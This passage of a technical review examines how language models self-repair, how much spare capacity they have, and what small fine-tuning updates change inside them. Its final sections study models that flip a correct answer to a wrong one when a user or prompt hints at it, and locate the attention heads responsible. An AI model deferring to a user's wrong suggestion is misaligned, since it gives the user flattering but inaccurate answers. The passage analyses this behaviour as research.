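Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is usually the release of a brake of this kind. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Within that range, the contribution of a later unit followed roughly a straight line:

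$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2. The unit then contributes −1 in normal operation and +1 when the signal disappears. To an experimenter, it would appear to start compensating for the lost signal, although it has responded to the signal in the same way throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 had a negative one. They call these 52 units counterweights. A rule fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well.

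Ahmad and colleagues offer this as a single explanation of self-repair, whereas *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have just one. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their claim, because they studied one main task and chose their units for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. They also tested the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with negative slopes.

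That result partly agrees with Gong and colleagues, who found that removing more of the mover heads made the backup heads contribute more. A gradual rise fits a response that is always active better than one that starts only after a failure. But the backup heads as a group already contributed in Mary's favour before any ablation, so not every component that compensates for a loss normally works against the right answer. Some already support it and contribute more when the signal weakens. Both kinds are in use during normal operation, so finding them does not show that the network has idle circuits available for new tasks.

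### What self-repair does to ablation tests

Self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it is, which can distort tests for shared circuits. Suppose a model uses one adder for both prices and dates but has a backup only for dates. Removing the adder would then harm performance only on prices, so the adder would wrongly look specific to prices.

The choice of ablation adds another complication. If a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero puts it four units below the midpoint, while the false statement is only one unit below. This exaggerates the signal for falsehood instead of removing the neuron's information about truth. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, $\lambda$ for the true statement is now −4. Later counterweights respond to this exaggerated signal, and the size of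 the exaggeration varies between pairs of statements.

Researchers can reduce these problems by ablating suspected backups together with the main circuit, or by holding the other components at their normal outputs. If the damage grows, self-repair was offsetting some of it.

Larger models do not necessarily repair themselves better. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task. They ablated enough mover heads in each to remove 0.5 points of direct support for the right name. In the model with 410 million weights, the other components made up for all of the loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 points were still missing from the output.

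Much of the repair in the smallest model came from two heads that normally reduce the score of the name the model is about to give, like the negative mover in GPT-2 Medium. After the damage, they reduced it less. These heads normally took about 1.1 points off Mary's lead in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model could recover less this way. The largest model did have backups, since blocking the heads that responded most increased the damage by about 0.30 points. But the responses of all the remaining heads added up to little, possibly because some worked against each other.

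All six models trained on the same text, but the largest had about 29 times as many weights as the smallest. The extra weights did not bring better protection, at least for this task. The researchers saw a similar overall trend when they stored the mover heads' weights less precisely, but the results were less regular when they deleted half of all the heads at random.

### Are language models overparameterised?

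A widely used rule recommends about 20 training tokens per weight to get the most from a fixed amount of computing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* that developers who want small models that are cheap to run now use up to 2,000. OLMo-2-1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens for roughly a billion weights, or 4,000 per weight.

A rough calculation shows that such a model cannot have surplus weights. At 16 bits per weight, OLMo-2-1B has 0.004 bits of storage for each training token, and even a model that follows the rule of 20 has only 0.8. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited data and computing, language models' loss would level off at about 1.9, which means that around 2.7 bits of each token would remain unpredictable. A model would need to store at least that much to reproduce its training text exactly, so by this measure ordinary language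 models are underparameterised.

Kim and colleagues also trained models that really are overparameterised. They used only 200 million tokens, repeated several times, and up to 1.4 billion weights, which is seven weights per token. With the usual settings, the model with 1.4 billion weights predicted new text worse than one with 600 million. Making weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual solved the problem, and the loss then fell steadily with size:

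$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The formula predicts that no single model trained in this way on the same data would get below 3.43, however large it was. Averaging the predictions of just three separately trained models with 300 million weights each did better than that. Kim and colleagues suggest, following earlier theory, that one model tends to learn only some of the useful features, while separate models learn different ones. If so, a large network does not automatically use its surplus weights to learn more features.

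*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) cites evidence that large language models can lose many of their deeper layers with negligible harm to performance. However, whether the harm is negligible depends on the test. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which compressed models kept good overall scores but did worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. The deleted weights may have contributed to abilities that the tests did not measure.

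Claim 4 therefore holds for language models only in some senses. They have prunable weights, interchangeable settings and at least some backup circuits, but usually no surplus weights. None of this shows that they can be specialised with little further training. Interchangeable settings all produce the same behaviour, but fine-tuning has to find nearby settings that do better on the new task.

### How a crowded network can have room

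Superposition seems to count against spare capacity, since a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must be crowded. But the amount of interference depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network can represent. If the features point in random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions and $k$ of them are active with equal strength, the typical interference with another feature is about

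$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, each active on one token in a thousand. About ten are active at a time, so the interference is about 0.1. Adding a feature that is active on one token in a million would barely change the interference, but adding another 10,000 features as common as the first would raise it to 0.14. Although the layer already has more features than dimensions, it has plenty of room for rare features and less for common ones.

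Specialisation can change which features are rare. A feature for a particular drug may almost never be active on ordinary web pages but come up constantly in medical notes. The notes also contain few recipes or football results, so features for those topics are active less often, and total feature activity need not rise. A general-purpose model that gains many common features without losing any would have more difficulty, because its total feature activity would rise.

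Crowding can even make a network easier to prune. If each feature is spread over many neurons, deleting a few neurons weakens every feature slightly but destroys none. Such a network would tolerate pruning even if all its neurons were in use.

### A proposal for much larger networks

In 2026 the essayist Gwern proposed training networks with a far greater surplus of weights. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern describes as speculative, suggests training models with more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. Very high learning rates would keep knocking the network out of solutions based on memorising until it reached one that computes the underlying rule, much as in grokking. The huge number of weights would provide smooth paths between solutions. Gwern expects such a model to remember few facts but generalise more like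 people do.

The essay calls GPT-3 highly overparameterised but elsewhere describes current networks as highly underparameterised. These statements are consistent if they refer to different kinds of redundancy. The first means that people can shrink GPT-3 a great deal. The second means that current networks have far fewer weights than they need to draw smooth boundaries between categories, so tiny changes to an input can make them misclassify it.

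The proposal remains a conjecture, and the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models with surplus weights can keep improving if something stops them from overfitting, but they used strong weight decay rather than very high learning rates, and the improvement was gradual rather than sudden. Their largest model had seven weights per token, while Gwern's smallest would have about 100,000 per word. In the experiments on regression and Markov chains, extra capacity often made it easier for a network to memorise its training tasks, so the high learning rates would have to overcome a tendency to memorise that grows with the size of the network.

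## Why a small change to the weights can make a specialist

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model independently, but it seldom needs to. Researchers have adapted models with billions of weights by training a few hundred numbers, and in one case only 13. Others have added random noise to a model's weights, kept the versions that scored well on a task and combined their answers by vote. The fifth claim is that shared circuits and spare capacity together make such specialisation easy, but both kinds of result have other possible explanations.

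### How many numbers fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom fine-tuning uses. They kept the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ fixed and trained only a short list $z$ of $d$ numbers, from which they calculated the new weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

$P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads each number in $z$ over all the weights. With $d = 2$, for example, training can only move the weights within a randomly chosen plane. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that allows a good solution. Aghajanyan and colleagues counted a solution as good if it reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

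RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019 with about 355 million weights, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases and 774 to recognise duplicate questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. The adjustable numbers set the model's position within a random slice of the space of possible weights. If only one setting of the weights solved the task, a random slice with 207 dimensions would almost certainly miss it, so there must be a great many good settings around the pretrained model.

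The 90% threshold is fairly lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% on a task where guessing gets 50%, the threshold is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining didn't include those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

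In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced a more practical way to train fewer numbers, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has $p$ rows and $q$ columns, $A$ is $p \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times q$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. LoRA trains $r(p+q)$ numbers instead of $pq$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with $r = 8$ trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and with $r = 1$ it trains 8,192.

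The rank limits what the update can respond to. For an input $x$, the layer now computes $Wx + A(Bx)$, so $B$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $A$ uses them to compute what is added to the output. With rank 1, the update measures the input along one direction and adds a proportional amount of one fixed direction to the output. Such an update could, for example, connect a feature the network already has to a later circuit that can use it.

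### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

Even with rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers for a model with 8 billion weights, because the model has many matrices and each is large. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer. TinyLoRA finds the directions in which each matrix has the strongest effect and adjusts how the matrix combines them. A short list of trained numbers controls the adjustment through fixed random matrices, and many of the model's matrices can share the same list.

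Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.6 billion weights. Training it on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 trained parameters, accuracy reached 95%.

These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that written solutions contain many irrelevant details, such as their exact wording, which the model has to use capacity to learn. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is relevant to the task.

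Few parameters does not mean little training, however. Three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, come to about 90,000 attempts.

The 15-point gain may also overstate how much the model learned about maths. In another experiment, with harder training problems and a different prompt format, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from adapting to the first experiment's format for problems and answers.

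Gains on harder maths are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six tests, including GSM8K and competition problems, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full training.

Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance. But size is not the only factor, because Llama models needed about ten times as many for similar results. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They suggest the model already has the knowledge it needs and training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their experiments cover only maths.

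### Random changes to the weights

If good settings are common around a pretrained model, it should be possible to find some by chance. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding a small random number to every weight. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change improves the model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

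Here $\varepsilon$ is the random change, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight. If the density is $\delta$, the chance that at least one of $N$ guesses succeeds is

$$1 - (1-\delta)^N$$

| Guesses | Density of 1 in 100 | Density of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | practically certain | 0.5% |

At a density of one in a hundred, 69 guesses give an even chance of success, but at one in a million the same chance takes about 693,000. A modest increase in computing therefore cannot make up for a very low density, and researchers need a method such as gradient descent that uses each result to choose the next step.

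Gan and Isola measured the density in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the share of random changes that matched or exceeded the original score rose from zero in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The density also rose with size when they counted only changes that improved the score by several points.

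Part of this increase may show only that large models tolerate noise better. If a random change makes a model lose a few correct answers and gain about as many, its score will match or exceed the original about half the time, even though the model is no better. An increase from 0% to 50% would therefore require only that random changes stop lowering the score on average. This objection applies less to the results for larger margins, but chance differences can also produce gains of a few points.

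### Specialists or noise?

Next, Gan and Isola asked whether the same random changes help with every task. They ranked 500 altered versions of each model on seven tasks covering maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. For each pair of tasks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Their measure of specialisation, which they call spectral discordance, is

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \text{average correlation}$$

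$\mathcal{D}$ is 0 if the same versions are best at every task, and 1 if performance on one task is unrelated to performance on the others. With seven tasks the maximum is about 1.17, which would mean that versions good at one task tend to be bad at the rest.

$\mathcal{D}$ rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola also found that individual versions did well on some tasks and worse on others. They conclude that a large model is surrounded by a thicket of specialists.

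But a value near 1 does not by itself show specialisation, because rankings produced entirely by chance are uncorrelated too. The trend with size could also arise because larger models tolerate changes to their weights better. In a small model, a damaging change probably lowers the scores on all seven tasks together, which makes the rankings similar. In a large model, where most changes have little effect on the scores, chance would have more influence on the rankings, and $\mathcal{D}$ would rise even without specialists. To rule this out, one could test whether a version keeps its advantage on fresh questions from the same task.

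### The toy experiment with varied curves

To find out what creates a thicket, Gan and Isola pretrained small MLPs to predict the next value of a curve from its recent values. They then made 1,000 random changes to the weights and compared how the resulting networks continued a straight line.

- **No pretraining.** Small changes to the weights hardly affected the predictions. Larger changes did, but still produced no good continuations.
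- **Pretraining on many kinds of curve.** The training data included straight lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and others. The altered networks continued the line in many different ways, and some of them fitted it well.
- **Pretraining on straight lines only.** The original network was already almost perfect, and the altered networks behaved much like it.

The network trained only on straight lines had no room to improve on this test, so we can learn little from its lack of improvement. The close similarity between its altered versions is more informative. A network pretrained on many kinds of curve may be unable to identify the kind from a short stretch, and a small change to the weights can shift its prediction towards a different one. On this reading, the random changes select among patterns that the network has already learned.

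This is some of the most direct evidence that varied pretraining makes later specialisation easier. But Gan and Isola did not look for circuits in these networks, and they leave open whether variety is also the critical factor in language models.

### Guessing and voting

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 altered versions of a model, tests each on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 versions then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

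They compared it with standard methods that used the same amount of computing for training. These included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and an evolution strategy, which *Evolution Strategies at Scale* applied to language models with billions of weights. An evolution strategy also tests random changes, but it combines their scores into a single update to the weights and repeats this many times. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

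| Model | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategy, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.9% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 82.9% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% |

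All five models are instruction-tuned. RandOpt beat both standard methods when they gave only one answer per question. When the evolution strategy also had 50 votes, it beat RandOpt on all five models. On Countdown, however, RandOpt was ahead on three models and the evolution strategy with voting was ahead on two.

The improvement from the 50 models can be trained into one. When Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on answers from the 50 versions, it scored 74.9% at 1.5 billion weights and 84.3% at 3 billion, close to the ensemble's results.

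On Countdown, RandOpt did not help GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) and helped Qwen2.5 0.5B only a little. The benefit increased sharply at about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the original models improved. Without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Performance levelled off as the number of guesses grew, which may mean that even the best solutions near the original weights can improve a model only by a limited amount.

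### Format, reasoning and votes

A model can fail a maths question by putting the right answer in the wrong place. With Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's improvement to fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 to solving problems the original model had got wrong. The ensemble also lost 0.7 points on problems the original model had solved. Better formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the gain. GRPO's improvement also came largely from better formatting.

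These figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, far below the 79.8% in the main comparison. The checks were probably stricter about format here, so the same proportions may not apply to the table.

The 12.3 points need not come from any version reasoning better than the original model, either. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a single attempt often fails, but the most common of 50 answers is usually right. Voting can therefore solve problems that a single attempt got wrong.

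Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) independently ran RandOpt on smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1,000 guesses, in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* Most of the improvement came from voting.

| Model and task | Original | Best single guess | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Countdown | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
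| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the version that scored best on the selection questions did slightly worse than the original model on new ones. When researchers pick the highest-scoring of many versions, its score is partly due to luck.

Cendra and colleagues used a more efficient search, which relied on earlier results to choose the next change. Among 200 versions tested on GSM8K, the top ones scored between 80% and 88% on the selection questions, but their accuracy on the test questions stayed at about 68% across that range.

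A strong single specialist seems to exist in at least one case. One of ten searches with the 3-billion-weight model found a version that scored 34.5% on Countdown, more than twice the original model's score. Later searches failed to find it again, even when they explored the same set of directions. That would be surprising if strong specialists were dense around the original weights.

### The same gains without changing the weights

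In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed more and more of the method. On Countdown, OLMo-3 7B scored 66.6% originally and 90.8% with RandOpt. Changing the weights in only one layer gave much of this improvement. Changing any single component of the first layer gave at least 85% of the improvement.

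Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed list of random numbers to these scores, so that one version might slightly favour "so" and another "therefore". They selected the best versions and let them vote, as in RandOpt. A further comparison used only the original model, which answered each question 50 times with some randomness in its choice of words. They took the most common answer.

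| Task | Original | Random weights | Random token scores | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Python programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Ordering sentences | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

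Random token scores did at least as well as random weights on five of the seven tasks, using 1,000 guesses where random weights used 5,000. In a wider comparison with equal numbers of guesses, 22 of 28 combinations of model and task showed no significant difference, and each method did better on three of the other six. Voting alone was nearly as good on most tasks. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for voting with the original OLMo model on Countdown, so their comparison may have made voting look much weaker than it is.

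Selection matters more when the original model is weak. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for random weights. In chemistry, some of the apparent improvement came from choosing the most common reaction type more often.

Dufour and colleagues also explain why changing weights and changing token scores have such similar effects. A small enough change to the weights shifts the token scores roughly in proportion. At the noise level they used, this approximation predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a change to the weights altered the model's preferred token.

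So RandOpt's gains do not require a thicket of specialists. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out a thicket, though. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's density measurements extend to 32 billion. Their findings also don't affect the results on intrinsic dimension and 13 parameters, which both came from single models without voting.

### A few directions that govern the score

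Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, give a geometric explanation of why small random searches work. Near a good setting of the weights, they approximate the score $R$ as

$$R(\theta^* + x) \approx R(\theta^*) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^2$$

where $x_i$ is how far the weights have moved from the best setting $\theta^*$ in direction $i$. The curvature $\lambda_i$ describes how sharply the score falls in that direction. Liang and colleagues propose that only a few directions have high curvature and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model. Most of the others hardly affect the score.

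Suppose there are seven such directions, and a random change helps if it moves the right way along all of them. It has a one-in-two chance of moving the right way along each, so the probability of success is $(1/2)^7$, or about one in 128. This probability is the same whether the model has a million weights or a billion. With 20 such directions, it falls to about one in a million. The number of directions that matter could therefore determine whether random guessing can improve a model.

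The same picture would explain why, with both GRPO and evolution strategies, the score on the training questions often rose quickly, peaked and then fell during fine-tuning with fixed settings. Training would first make rapid progress along the few steep directions, while random movement along the many flat ones would slowly add up until it lowered the score.

To test their account, Liang and colleagues sampled random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. When the noise was small enough, the best of 30 changes improved the score on all three tasks at every model size, and larger models did not need more changes to be sampled. The improvement in even the smallest model suggests that the contrast Gan and Isola found between small and large models depends partly on the noise level. Gan and Isola measured density with noise about three times as strong as the noise Liang and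 colleagues used to compare different numbers of changes.

But the best of 30 changes will usually look like an improvement even if none of them helps. If chance alone moves each score by about 2 points, the best of 30 will appear to gain about 4. Liang and colleagues measured the gain on the same questions they used to pick the best change. They also inferred the curvature from the results of training rather than measuring it fully.

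If the best random changes move the weights usefully along the same few directions, averaging them should preserve that shared movement and cancel much of the rest. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the selected models into one, the score on Countdown rose by only 1.8 points, and the score on MATH-500 fell by 1.3. This is evidence that the changes RandOpt selects don't have much in common, but it is not evidence about whether gradient descent depends on a few directions.

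### Latent circuits or spare capacity?

If a few directions do govern the score, there are two possible explanations for why the network has them. The latent-circuit explanation is that pretraining has already built the circuits a task needs, and a small change makes the network use them more often or in the right circumstances. A direction then has a large effect on the score if it strengthens or weakens one of these circuits. The spare-capacity explanation is that a large network has many weights it can change to learn new skills without losing what it has already learned.

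Random guessing fails completely on an untrained network, which has plenty of unused capacity but no useful circuits. The intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Base fell during pretraining, although the number of weights stayed the same. Qwen and Llama models of similar size needed very different numbers of trained parameters. In all three cases, what the network had learned mattered, and its size could not explain the difference.

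The 13-parameter result is also evidence for latent circuits, since 26 bytes leave little room to store a new method of solving maths problems. The training could instead adjust how the model uses methods it already has. But none of these experiments identified the circuits or tested whether other tasks share them, and a large collection of separate circuits could make fine-tuning just as easy as shared ones would.

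Spare capacity may still help by making changes safer. Gan and Isola's larger models tolerated noise that damaged the smaller ones, as one would expect if most of the additional directions were nearly flat. But if the random changes did create specialists that were worse at other tasks, the improvements did not come simply from using idle weights, because a network could use idle weights to gain a skill without getting worse at anything else.

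### Separating redundancy from good pretraining

Larger models usually have both more capacity and better pretraining, so comparing sizes does not show which one makes fine-tuning easier. Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to pretrain models of many sizes with one method and compare their intrinsic dimensions, but this would have taken too much computing. Even that experiment would not fully separate capacity from better pretraining, because the larger models would probably also predict text better.

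In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes that predicted text equally well. They generated simplified text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible prediction error. Once a model reaches that error, making it larger can't improve its predictions. The larger models still did better on later tasks, even when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on their activations.

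Liu and colleagues point out that a large network could copy a smaller one and set its extra weights to zero, in which case the two would later perform equally well. The large network performed better, so training must have found a different internal solution. The better solutions also tended to be flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights harmed their predictions less.

This supports the idea that size helps in ways beyond better prediction, but not necessarily through redundancy. The extra capacity may have helped the network learn more useful features during pretraining, which would not require any of it to be idle afterwards. Models of the same size also kept improving on later tasks when pretraining continued after the prediction error had stopped falling, so models with equal error can differ in how well they do on later tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models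 Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites other cases in which a lower pretraining error did not improve performance on later tasks or even made it worse.

A cleaner test would start with one pretrained model and make an enlarged copy that gives the same predictions, for example by splitting each neuron in two, as Martinelli and colleagues describe. Both models would have the same circuits, but the enlarged one would have more redundancy. Researchers could then fine-tune both on the same small dataset, adjusting the learning rate for each. If the enlarged model learned faster or lost less of its other abilities, redundancy would be the likely cause.

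## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

A small update to the weights could help a model make better use of circuits formed in pretraining, or it could create new ones, and test scores might be identical in both cases. To find out which happened, researchers run the model on the same text before and after fine-tuning and look for the activations that cause its answers to differ.

### Moving activations between two models

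Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Cross-model patching uses one prompt and two models.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but overwrite the activations of some chosen components with the saved ones.
3. Let the base model finish with its own weights, and measure how much of the improvement returns.

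The share recovered is calculated as in ordinary patching, except that the base model's score replaces the score on the corrupted prompt and the fine-tuned model's score replaces the score on the clean one. For example, if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 80% and the patched base model reaches 70%, the patch has recovered three quarters of the gain. Copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one shows what the fine-tuned model loses. In either direction, the receiving model can use the copied activations only if the two models represent information in compatible forms.

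*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced this method to explain why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at an unrelated entity-binding task, matching objects to seven boxes. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that performs this task in the base model. Some heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass the position to the end of the prompt, and a final group retrieves the object from that position. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

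| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

In the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the circuit inherited from Llama-7B performed better by itself than the whole of Llama-7B. Copying the activations of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the model they came from.

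The circuit had also grown. Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models directly and found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning seems to have brought more heads into an existing method. But the researchers left every MLP block in place, so their tests could have missed changes there. Llama-7B could also do the task far better than chance (14%) before fine-tuning, so there was already a working circuit to improve.

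### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues knew exactly what the network could do before fine-tuning, because they had written some of its abilities into the weights with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a transformer.

One such network counted how often one letter occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Suppose the old letter is *a*, the new one is *b*, and every fine-tuning string has two more *b*s than *a*s. The network can get every training answer right by still counting *a*s and adding 2. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$.

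After fine-tuning, the network no longer gave the old answers, but a linear probe could still recover them from its activations. Removing a few weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back, as did a few steps of further training on the original task. Jain and colleagues found much the same in small transformers trained in the ordinary way to count and index symbols, and some supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

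These experiments show that fine-tuning can hide an ability while leaving it intact, but not how often a useful new skill is only a wrapper. A wrapper was unusually easy to learn here because the old count always differed from the right answer by a fixed amount.

### Misleading cues and a few attention heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one circuit through several stages of training. They studied why language models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, they used four kinds of cue:

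- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B";
- a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model;
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option;
- an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong answer marked as correct.

An answer has flipped if the model answers correctly without the cue but chooses the wrong option with it. Gupta and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output at the end of the cued prompt with its output on the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed, then patched the top eight together.

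Intervening on the top eight heads reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, across all four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test flips had also been used to select the heads, which may have raised its figure a little. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

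To check that the heads were not each specialised for one kind of cue, Gupta and colleagues selected them using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. Patching the heads still reversed 81% to 98% of flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma. This is good evidence of reuse, but all four tasks end with the choice of an option letter, so some of the heads may be involved in answering multiple-choice questions generally. When Llama answered open questions, patching the circuit reversed only 7% of flips, hardly more than patching random heads did. In the smaller Gemma-2-2b, the figure was 16%.

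### The heads were there before post-training

Gupta and colleagues tested the common view that this weakness comes from post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They replaced the query and output weights of six of the heads in an assistant model with the base model's weights. If post-training had put cue-following into these weights, the swap should have weakened it. But Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, still chose the cued option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before the swap.

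Gupta and colleagues showed in a control that copying weights can change this behaviour. Copying the first 12 layers of the assistant into the base model raised the share from 21% to 90%. Most of the important heads are in later layers, so post-training appears to have changed the inputs to those heads more than the heads themselves.

The base models also followed cues when the question came as plain text. Among questions that both versions could answer, Llama's base model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 75%, compared with 58% for Meta's assistant version. In the chat format used for assistants, the base model rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. Comparing the models only in that format would therefore wrongly suggest that post-training causes cue-following, when it sometimes reduces it.

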